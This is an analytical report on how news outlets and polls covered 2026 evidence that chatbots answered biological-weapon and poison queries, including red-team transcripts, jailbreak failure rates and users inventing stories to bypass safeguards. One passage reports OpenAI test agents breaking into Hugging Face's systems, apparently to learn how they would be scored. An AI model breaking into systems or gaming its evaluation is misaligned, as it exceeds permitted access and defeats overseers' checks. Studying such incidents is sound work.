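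Smaller changes added to the exaggeration. LiFO's Greek report *Τα AI chatbots μπορούν να περιγράψουν πώς φτιάχνονται βιολογικά όπλα* changed "more than a dozen" conversations to dozens and referred to secret information in a subheading, although the same article explained that much of it was online. *Experts warn of chatbot cunning in biological weapon tests*, on the technology site Techstrong, attributed Relman's phrase about one unnamed chatbot to "experts" and applied it to AI models generally. Extracts can also mislead through omission. The MIT Media Lab's page for Dance's article reproduces only the passages about Esvelt, who works at MIT, and none of the companies' replies.

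An article's distance from the original was not the deciding factor in what it kept. La Nación's *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, a translation for Argentine readers, kept the sentence saying that a catastrophe was unlikely. *Qué se sabe de los bots de IA*, in the Chilean La Tercera, retold the story in its own words and still included the reference to the Swiss watch.

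### A specialist's mixed verdict

Matt Lubin, who writes a weekly newsletter on biosecurity, describes himself as a "microbiologist-in-training" (Reletter's directory entry, *Bio-Security Stack*). In *Five Things* on 3 May, Lubin (2026) wrote, "I don't love the article", but added that he was glad such a large newspaper had covered his field.

Lubin did not give his reasons, but the rest of the issue suggests one. He worries less about a complete novice with a chatbot than about a clever person who uses an AI agent to adapt specialised biological software. His evidence was a new GovAI case study in which an AI engineer with no background in biology did this kind of work over a weekend. He headed the item "Confirmed", which is too strong for one person's attempt with no comparison group, done entirely on a computer. Still, he was drawing attention to a kind of misuse that the Times transcripts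 could not illustrate, because they came from conversations with general chatbots.

Others used the article without questioning it. *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026), an essay on an effective altruism forum, compares the transcripts with the 2023 White House demonstration to show how the danger has developed. The two are not independent evidence, because both are demonstrations by scientists and Esvelt was involved in both.

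### Confidentiality agreements

Because Relman could not name the chatbot, nobody outside the company can check whether the product is still on sale, whether its safeguards now work, or whether its system card mentioned what he found. He told a national newspaper that the company's changes were inadequate, but this put no pressure on the company because readers did not know which one it was. Instead, suspicion fell on every developer. Techstrong described his experience immediately after naming Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so readers could easily have assumed that he had tested one of their products.

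There are legitimate reasons for such agreements. A tester may see commercial plans useful to competitors and an unreleased model, perhaps with weaker protections than the public version. If testers could publish whatever they found, companies might invite fewer of them, or only friendly ones. Secrecy also gives a company time to fix a failure before anyone can exploit it. In Relman's case, private reporting did lead the company to add safeguards.

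Vaccaro and colleagues object that much red-teaming happens "behind closed doors" and reaches the public only as a brief summary in a system card, with too little detail for anyone to repeat the work. The company chooses what goes into that summary. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a similar trade-off when developers limit access to a model, which may prevent some misuse but also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the model can do.

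The arguments for secrecy are stronger for the details of a test than for the company's identity. Naming the developer reveals no biological information. It could direct an attacker to a weak product, but that concern fades once the company has fixed the problem, unless the old version remains available. The Times article does not give the terms of Relman's agreement, so it is unclear whether his silence had an end date. An agreement could let a tester state, after a fixed period, which model he tested, what kind of failure he found and whether he thought the repair adequate. Security researchers already disclose software flaws in roughly this way. Companies would lose some control over their publicity, which matters to them but is a poor reason to keep the public uninformed.

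### Information hazards in journalism

Even without a confidentiality agreement, the Times could not have printed the conversations in full. Esvelt and other scientists worried that news articles about these risks might guide attackers, and a newspaper can't withdraw instructions that millions of people have already seen. Most readers lose nothing by not knowing the pathogen's name, because few of them could have judged its importance.

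But the withheld text is also the evidence readers needed to judge how dangerous the chats were. Google maintained that the information in Esvelt's chats was public and harmless, and Esvelt that it was dangerous. Anyone with the transcripts and a search engine could have begun to judge between them, but readers had neither the transcripts nor the subjects to search for, so they had to choose whom to trust. AIDirectory, a website that lists AI products, told its visitors that no credible public evidence supported the claim that scientists had given the Times such transcripts. The Times's article is evidence that they had, but the website was closer to the truth about the contents, which the public cannot inspect.

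The Times printed the general idea behind several of Esvelt's examples but left out Relman's pathogen and other specifics. Some specialists would have made different choices about what to withhold, and a concept that looks harmless to an editor may be what an attacker was missing. The article could also have encouraged someone who had never considered using a chatbot to try one. But without the article, the public would have had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. Esvelt argued that companies can't fix a problem if no expert has warned them about it, though an expert can give that warning in private.

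Much of the information readers lacked would not have helped an attacker. The Times could have reported how many of its seven reviewers found each answer accurate, how many thought a competent person could find the same material in a day's searching, and how many attempts the scientists had made. Marshall and colleagues took this approach, publishing refusal rates for every model while restricting most of the prompts to vetted researchers and anonymising the one subject on which nearly all the models failed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes hold sensitive study plans in a restricted archive, where independent reviewers can examine them before the research begins.

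It is still uncertain whether publicity makes chatbots safer, as the scientists who spoke to the Times hoped. Gemini became much more cautious between May and July, after the article singled out Google's products. GPT-5.5 became less cautious over the same weeks, although the article also criticised ChatGPT.

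## Users who asked for weapons help, and when the public was told

The chats that scientists gave the New York Times in April 2026 showed how a chatbot might answer an expert playing an attacker, but not whether anyone was seriously asking such questions. On 25 July, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and that some had received detailed answers. Much of this information came from insiders, not from an OpenAI announcement. In September, Anthropic published its own account of five worrying cases in which Claude was used for biological research.

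### What insiders told the Journal

In a Gizmodo article, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, Pearl (2026) writes that the Journal relied on current and former employees of leading AI developers, including OpenAI, and on policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. Some answers were reportedly simple enough for a high-school student to follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". The Journal attributed that verdict to "people familiar with the matter", so its readers had the experts' opinion only second-hand.

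"Hundreds" is a small number for a product with hundreds of millions of users. It leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice, and it includes people who were merely curious or were testing the chatbot. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a report for South Korea's Electronic Times, noted that the number who received detailed answers was undisclosed and that the level of detail varied among people who asked dangerous questions.

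OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons. Poisons do not spread from person to person, so fewer than half of the requests involved a weapon that could start an epidemic, and the possible death toll from the rest is lower. But preparing a poison may take less laboratory skill than growing a virus, so the sceptics' usual objection, that a novice could not carry out the instructions, is weaker for the requests about poisons.

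The users' intentions are just as uncertain. One user asked how to make a toxin, received a detailed explanation and then mentioned wanting to kill his parents, according to the Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*. But the article also reports that some users invented stories about their families to get past the safeguards, so even an explicit threat may have been part of a trick. Pearl thought the Journal strongly implied that these were real uses rather than tests. These conversations are better evidence than the scientists' transcripts that people outside the laboratory ask for this kind of help, but asking for help is very different from attempting an attack.

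### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI in effect confirmed that it had received the requests when it told the Journal what most of them were about. It also said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests the models before release and can "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain harmful biological information. None of this contradicts the insiders, because a model designed to refuse can still sometimes answer. Pearl's article includes no denial that some users received detailed instructions.

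Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reported that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked most of the requests. This would be an important point in the company's favour, but it is uncertain because other accounts of the Journal's investigation do not mention it.

OpenAI's tests suggest how a case like this one could happen despite good safeguards. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the thinking version of GPT-5 avoided unsafe answers to 99.5% of prompts about non-violent crime that used a known jailbreak. If 300 users each made ten attempts and the model failed at the same rate, it would give about 15 unsafe answers. The real failure rate for biology could be higher or lower, because the published figure covers a different subject and real users change their approach when one fails.

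### The change to GPT-5's rating

The insiders' most serious claim about OpenAI's decisions was that it lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, they said OpenAI had internally flagged the model as high-risk that summer and that employees had kept finding problematic responses after its release.

OpenAI announced the high rating in GPT-5's system card on 7 August 2025, the day it released the model, and described it as a precaution like the one it had taken with ChatGPT agent in July. Almost a year later, Business Today put the rating in its headline and described it as the result of an internal testing process. A reader who had not seen the system card could easily have concluded that OpenAI had kept the rating secret.

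The lower rating, however, was news. In May 2026 the system card's introduction still gave the rating as "High" and did not mention a change. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". That promise does not clearly cover rating changes between releases, although such changes can matter just as much to the public.

The Decoder gives no reason for the change, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has offered one. Better tests might have shown that GPT-5 was less useful to novices than the company had feared, and a precautionary rating is supposed to change when the evidence changes. Anthropic had said in 2025 that it might relax its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 on the same grounds. But a "High" rating requires extra safeguards, which can inconvenience customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer a lower one.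 Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the evidence behind the decision.

The Journal also reported that executives had told staff the models should not refuse requests too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The concern was reasonable, since the BioTIER tests of 2026 showed that a cautious model may refuse harmless requests too. But it would be a poor reason to change the rating, which is meant to describe what the model can do.

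OpenAI had tried to reduce this problem by training GPT-5 to give "safe completions". When a question had both good and bad uses, the model was supposed to answer in general terms and leave out details that someone could act on, rather than answer fully or refuse. OpenAI reported that this made the model safer and more helpful than o3. The method should have prevented the step-by-step guides that insiders described, so those guides would count as failures of the safeguards even if every user had been harmless.

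It is also unclear which model the lower rating covered. GPT-5 is a family of models, and the system card gave the "High" rating to the thinking version. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology in February 2026 and did the same for the models in its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). It therefore did not apply a lower rating to all later models, whatever it decided about GPT-5 in the autumn.

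### When OpenAI contacts the police

The Journal's sources said OpenAI banned the users' accounts but did not notify the authorities. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, the company's stated rule is to alert the police when a conversation points to a credible and imminent risk of harm. US law does not generally require AI companies to report such requests.

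A year earlier, OpenAI had described its policy differently. In June 2025 the technology site BGR quoted it as saying that it might involve law enforcement in "egregious cases". Someone who spends months learning to make a weapon could make egregious requests long before posing an imminent risk. The two statements may reflect a change of policy or just different wording, but a rule based on imminence suits biological weapons poorly because they take a long time to prepare.

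The user who mentioned killing his parents shows how hard the rule is to apply. A sincere threat would be a good reason to call the police, but if he had made it up to manipulate the chatbot, the call would have sent officers to someone who had done nothing dangerous. OpenAI may have had information about his account that suggested whether he was sincere, but published reports do not explain how it decided.

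Reporting everyone would also do harm. If 400 people asked such questions and one in 100 had a real plan, the police would receive the names of 396 harmless people along with the four dangerous ones. Some of the 396 would be scientists or novelists, and others might stop using the service for legitimate work. However, trained staff could examine each of a few hundred cases a year, so the number of requests is not a good excuse for missing a serious threat. Banning an account achieves little if its owner can switch to another chatbot. The Journal found that users had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions.

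### How other outlets retold the story

The Journal's report reached readers in several countries within days, but retellings left out some of its qualifications. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) opened by stating that hundreds of users had asked for instructions and that ChatGPT had provided "detailed, workable answers". This implies that all of them received such answers, although the article later attributed the experts' alarm to only some responses.

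CybersecAsia also wrote that OpenAI's upgrade had prompted a surge in dangerous requests. Better detection could explain part of that rise, because a company that starts looking harder for dangerous requests will find more of them even if users behave the same way. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it used automated monitoring to flag conversations about biology, as NTI described at the time.

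The OECD's automated monitor recorded the Journal's story as a case of harm, as it had the Times's investigation. In the entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, an AI system classified the story as an incident and listed death and injury among the types of harm, although the story was about questions and answers, not casualties. The entry also stated that the answers "have been verified as accurate" and left out the doubt about what the users intended.

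Other journalists asked whether the chatbot had helped more than ordinary sources would have, a question experts have raised since 2023. The Decoder called this an open question. According to the subheading of Pearl's article, reliable books were probably more dangerous than AI models for now. He gave the example of fighters from the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had reportedly asked a chatbot for advice about motorcycles that they could have found in a good manual. The comparison does not settle whether ChatGPT's answers about weapons were as easy to find elsewhere, but it made the issue of uplift easy for general readers to understand.

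The story's focus on ChatGPT does not show that OpenAI's product was worse than its competitors', because OpenAI employees were among the sources, and employees know most about their own company. A newspaper with equally well-placed sources at Google or xAI might have published a similar story about Gemini or Grok.

### How long the public waited

The length of the delay depends on which event one counts from. According to the Romanian article, the conversations that the Journal examined took place in early 2026, while other accounts describe requests going back to summer 2025.

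| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates GPT-5's thinking version "High" | 7 August 2025 | The same day | None |
| First requests in the Journal's story | Summer 2025 | 25 July 2026 | Up to a year |
| OpenAI lowers GPT-5's rating | Autumn 2025 | 25 July 2026 | 8 to 11 months |
| Some of the conversations the Journal described | Early 2026 | 25 July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
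| Anthropic stops the five cases in its report | December 2025 to August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | From a few weeks to 9 months |

OpenAI disclosed its cautious decision immediately, but the public learned of the less cautious one from a newspaper many months later. This does not prove concealment, because companies normally publish a system card at launch and have no such routine for later changes. Still, a public document continued to describe a rating that, according to the insiders, OpenAI had since lowered.

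Anthropic's delay was sometimes not much shorter. A company may need time to investigate a case without alerting the people involved. Collecting several cases in one report makes it easier to see what they have in common, and also lets the company choose what to include and when to publish.

Insiders and companies have different reasons to be selective. An employee who lost an argument over safeguards has more reason to describe the model's worst answers than to mention how often it refused. Anonymity protects the employee's career but makes the account harder to check. A company has reason to describe the misuse it stopped and to say less about useful answers the model gave before anyone intervened. Neither insiders nor companies can count the users who were never detected.

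### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September covered cases the company found and stopped between December and August. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), published by Axios the next day, reported that Anthropic had described five potential instances of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers had asked Claude for help with gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, in which scientists make a pathogen more capable in a laboratory to learn how it might cause a pandemic.

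Scientists in legitimate laboratories do this kind of work to prepare for natural outbreaks, though many people consider it too risky. Someone developing a weapon might run the same experiment and ask Claude the same questions. The conversation can show what the user was trying to do, how much he knew and whether Claude helped, but usually not what he planned to do with the result, especially if he knew the company might be watching.

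Anthropic acknowledged that intent was hard to determine and that sophisticated users can hide their motives. It wrote that the cases were evidence of significant research, with both peaceful and harmful uses, associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls", and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". This is a narrower claim than saying that Anthropic had stopped five weapons programmes.

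Evading the regional restrictions makes the cases more suspicious, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic does not offer Claude in every country, so a scientist in an excluded country has to get around the restrictions even for harmless work. A link to a state is also ambiguous, since governments pay for vaccine research as well as weapons. Stronger evidence would have to come from outside the chats, such as the laboratory's other projects, purchases or military connections. Governments can investigate those far better than an AI company.

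The report also supported measures that Anthropic wanted. It concluded that protecting this kind of information would require companies to check users' accounts and institutions, and to retain some data to detect misuse. These recommendations are reasonable given the cases in which the text of a conversation was not enough. But they favour companies that can afford identity checks, and would require users to give up some privacy based on examples that outsiders cannot examine.

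Bettelheim and Owens reported the uncertainty about intent and quoted Anthropic's main qualification. But their article opened with that week's warnings about AI destroying humanity, which made the five cases look like early signs of a much larger disaster. The New York Times also conveyed the uncertainty in its coverage of the same report, and put "possible" in the headline.

By the end of September, the cases had been reduced to a clause in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, which said Anthropic had blocked scientists from using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The article kept the word "could" but left out how difficult it was to establish intent. It also placed the clause among examples of AI agents breaking into computer systems without permission, which merged deliberate misuse by people and loss of control into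 one general story about dangerous AI.

### A criminal case and a warning from MI5

A criminal investigation can find evidence that a chat does not contain. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat have alleged a plot involving ricin, a deadly poison, but it is unclear whether answers from an AI system helped. People tried to make ricin long before chatbots existed, so proof that a suspect used one would not show that he needed it. To show that, investigators would have to compare the dates and content of the answers with what he already knew, what he found elsewhere and what he then did. Police and prosecutors may have good reason to mention a suspect's use of AI, because it can help show planning, but they do not have to prove that AI made him more capable to win a conviction.

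In October 2026 the director of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, added an official warning. An intelligence chief may know of secret cases, which is a reason to take the warning seriously, but the public cannot check how many there are or what role AI played in them. Security services also benefit when the public takes new threats seriously, because they depend on public money and legal powers.

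The Guardian also reported Filippa Lentzos's view that AI mainly amplifies existing expertise. Lentzos had criticised alarming headlines about chatbots in a 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. If she is right, trained scientists and organised groups are a greater concern than complete beginners. Anthropic's two virus cases fit this view, since they involved researchers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a related point, that AI could help a terrorist group with skilled members work out why an experiment had failed.

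Bettelheim and Owens cited an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security experts. Of these, 70% said that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. The experts thought the main threat was that AI would make the work easier for less-skilled people and states. The 70% combines those who see a danger now with those who expect one soon, so it does not show how many believe that current models already make a difference.

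### Laws proposed before and after the story

CybersecAsia discussed two bills in the US Congress alongside the Journal's findings, but neither is clearly a response to them. Lawmakers introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026, the month before the story appeared. The act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

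The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Business Today linked the proposal to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a loss-of-control incident. Shutting down a system would be an extreme response to a few hundred dangerous questions from its users.

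CybersecAsia presented a third measure as a direct response, a letter in which AI industry leaders urged Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The article gives no date for the letter, so it does not establish that the Journal's story prompted it. Screening could stop someone who had obtained instructions from a book, a colleague or an AI model without safeguards, which better chatbot safeguards cannot do. It would do less about poisons made without synthetic DNA, the subject of most of the requests to ChatGPT.

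The reporting bill is more relevant to the delay. If it had been in force in autumn 2025, OpenAI might have had to tell the government within a week about detailed weapons instructions, depending on whether the law counted a chatbot's answer as a safety incident. The public could still have waited until July, because the reports would go to officials, according to CybersecAsia.

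## What news coverage and opinion polls show

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pollsters rarely ask about the dangers that developers' safety evaluations look for, such as a novice making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. A large study of news coverage doesn't show how much attention these dangers get, because it counts stories about weapons together with stories about propaganda and fraud.

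### How much of the coverage concerns misuse

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted news articles about AI by the harms they described. They searched a news database for 40 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition" and managed to download 31,252 English-language articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified 12,385 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. For 300 harms that the researchers had sorted by hand, the model's categories mostly matched theirs.

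About a third of the 12,385 articles described harm in the category "malicious actors and misuse". The share ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. Only socioeconomic and environmental harms, such as lost jobs and rising inequality, were more common, at about 36%. An article could fall into more than one category.

Catastrophic misuse is only part of that third. Besides cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the category includes disinformation, surveillance, fraud and scams, and Allaham and colleagues published figures only for the whole category. Their examples suggest that biological weapons were a small part of it. They found "very few instances" of articles in left-leaning American outlets about AI advising terrorist groups on such weapons. Right-leaning outlets gave misuse the most attention, at 43% of their articles compared with 36% in left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning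 examples are mostly complaints that governments or companies were using AI to promote left-wing views.

The categories also place a model's "dangerous capabilities", including the ability to help develop weapons, under safety failures rather than misuse. A story about a chatbot that might help a terrorist could therefore fall under either category, depending on whether the reporter emphasised the terrorist or the chatbot's capabilities.

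The differences between countries are hard to interpret. The seven-point gap between Britain and the United States is too large to be due to chance, but the two samples contain different kinds of publication. The Guardian supplied 38% of the British articles, while three business titles, Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, supplied about a quarter of the American ones. Business reporters may write less about crime and propaganda. South Africa contributed only 206 articles from three outlets, so the true figure there could easily be 27% or 39% rather than the 33% measured. Paywalls and dead links also kept the researchers from downloading more than four-fifths of the articles they found.

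Misuse ranks similarly in news coverage and in academic writing about AI risk. It was the second most common category in the news and the third most common in the academic documents behind the risk categories that Allaham and colleagues used. The academic documents mention misuse more often than news articles do, with 71% of them including it, but they are lists of AI risks, so each one covers many dangers, while a news article may cover only one or two. This makes the rankings a fairer comparison than the percentages.

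The study's articles end in October 2024, before the precautionary warnings of 2025, Claude Mythos Preview and the newspaper investigations of 2026. A repeat of the study would have to report weapons and cyberattacks separately to show how much space these later stories received.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Some researchers argue that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used real headlines that ChatGPT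 had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

In the first experiment, people who had read headlines about existential risks rated AI's ability to cause such disasters 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had read nothing. The difference was similar in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. Reading these headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, which participants in the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones.

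The paper's title is more definite than its results justify. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

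Hoes and Gilardi define existential risk mainly as AI escaping human control, so their experiments are weak evidence of how stories about terrorists or hackers using AI affect readers. They also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, whereas regular readers may see such stories for months.

Newspapers and governments may behave differently from individual readers. A person can worry about both epidemics and biased hiring software, but newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the experiments as evidence that concern about one risk does not distract individuals from another. It leaves open whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention are affected.

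### Polls before the summer of 2026

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI could threaten humanity's future. Most of the warnings about chatbots and biological weapons came later, so they cannot explain that figure.

A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, came closer to asking about deliberate misuse. Nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States in the next 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). The question didn't specify the kind of attack, so someone who imagined a disabled power grid and someone who imagined a flood of fake videos could have given the same answer. It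 also didn't cover the lone attackers and terrorist groups at the centre of the debate about chatbots.

Chapman University runs a survey in which Americans rate how much they fear many different things. In spring 2026, AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Both ranked above cyberterrorism, but the survey did not link cyberterrorism to AI, so the ranking does not prove that people consider AI-assisted hacking a minor danger. Neither of the two highest-ranked AI fears involves mass casualties.

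### The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings of September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Neither company knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI safety, published independent reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test would score them.

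In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development of advanced AI.

The break-in was a loss of control, and the September warnings were about AI destroying humanity rather than criminals using it. People who followed the news that month would have heard much more about AI escaping human control than about biological weapons.

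### What the autumn polls asked

Politico's poll, conducted by the British firm Public First, asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which the article rounds up to "about two-thirds". Without the "moderate" answers, the total would be 37%, and the headline could not have referred to a majority.

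In a CBS News and YouGov poll, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. 55% thought slower development would be a good thing, while 13% thought it would be bad. Respondents could have taken "serious harm" to mean unemployment as easily as an epidemic, so the 73% figure does not measure concern about catastrophic misuse specifically.

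When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two dangers that CBS News had treated separately, 52% said they feared AI in the hands of people more, and 33% said they feared autonomous agents more.

| Poll | Interviews | Adults | Margin of error | Reported question closest to catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | 2.2 points | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? |
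| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | 2.5 points | Do you worry that people will use AI models to harm others? |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | 3 points | Have AI companies done enough to prevent serious harm? |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | 1,202 | About 3.6 points (estimate) | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so? |

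The last column paraphrases the questions. Only the CBS News and Quinnipiac questions separate misuse from loss of control, and neither mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks, so respondents who worry about people using AI to harm others may have been thinking of phone scams with cloned voices rather than a catastrophe.

On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Daily Sabah added that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That question also concerns loss of control, although some respondents may have taken "human control" to include stopping criminals.

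The gap between Democrats and Republicans varied with the question. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious" in a September poll for the Economist. The gap was narrower in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. CBS News reported that views did not closely follow party. Trump had by then dismissed the warnings and opposed a slowdown, so answers about speed may partly reflect what people think of him.

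### Whether the events changed people's minds

These polls came after weeks of alarming news, and 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the reports about AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the few questions that pollsters had also asked earlier in the year provide little evidence that the news caused the fear.

In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, Bloomberg). In September, after the break-in and the warnings, the figure was 53%, so most of the increase came before the summer. Given the sample sizes, the true change between March and September could be anything from a seven-point fall to a three-point rise, so the news may have had a small effect that the poll missed.

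Reuters/Ipsos found that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster first asked in March. But the rise could be chance. If the August sample was similar to September's, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between them has a margin of about four.

Both questions are about AI's effects in general. People might have become much more afraid of a disaster without changing their view of AI in daily life, so a repeated question about catastrophe would be a better test. Even a clear rise in concern would not identify the cause, because local campaigns against data centres were growing and the midterm elections were approaching, and either could have made people more hostile to AI.

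People who were already worried probably paid more attention to the slowdown news, so comparing those who followed it with those who didn't would not show whether the news made people more worried. Hoes and Gilardi avoided this problem by randomly assigning the headlines each person read. A pollster can't do that with a national news story, but could interview the same people before and after it.

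The answers also suggest that people don't simply fear whatever is in the news. The summer's biggest AI story was about agents that attacked without being told to, yet in both polls that included the question, more people worried about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. People's familiarity with human fraud and hacking may matter more than a few weeks of headlines.

### How to read Quinnipiac's 19-point gap

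The poll's published margin of error applies to a single percentage, though readers often compare it with a gap such as the 19 points between 52% and 33%. A gap between two answers to the same question is less certain than either percentage, because a person who switches from one answer to the other lowers one figure and raises the other.

For two shares p₁ and p₂ in a simple random sample of n people, the 95% margin on the gap is:

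1.96 × √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n]

With shares of 0.52 and 0.33 and 1,202 people, this gives 5.1 points.

The true margin is wider because pollsters weight their results. If a sample has too few young men, for example, each young man's answer counts for more, so the result depends more heavily on a few people. For Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, the simple formula for one percentage gives a margin of 2.6 points, but Quinnipiac reported 3.3, about 26% more. A similar increase would widen the margin on the September gap from 5.1 points to about 6.

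The real gap is therefore probably between 13 and 25 points. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, so Quinnipiac was right to report that more Americans are concerned about people using AI than about autonomous agents.

In the press release, Brian O'Neill, a computing professor at Quinnipiac, described Americans as "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. A forced-choice question can't show this, because it records which danger worries each person more, but not by how much. Suppose 52 people rate their fear of misuse at 8 out of 10 and of agents at 7, while 33 others rate misuse at 2 and agents at 9. More people would choose misuse, 52 to 33, but the average fear would be higher for agents (7.8) than for misuse (5.7).

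The format also doesn't show how many people fear both dangers equally. Some of them probably chose an answer almost at random, and others may be among the 12% who gave no opinion. Only 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, but others may have held that view without mentioning it. The 33% is not the share of Americans who fear autonomous AI, since most people in the CBS News poll worried about models acting on their own.

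### What experts fear and what the public fears

Surveys of experts seldom separate biological weapons from other threats either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts can read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and change their ratings. One of the 24 risks they considered, "weapons and cyberattacks", grouped biological weapons with malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical and nuclear arms.

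The experts gave this risk a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new precautions were taken, with a 95% interval from 15% to 28%. With practical and affordable precautions, the estimate fell to 12%. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so computer crime that killed no one could count if the losses were large enough.

The 21% is therefore not an estimate of the danger from biological weapons. Righetti's model of a lone biological attacker gave a yearly probability of about 1% even with substantial help from AI, or roughly 5% over five years. The two figures describe different events, but a headline about experts and "weapons" could easily lead readers to confuse them.

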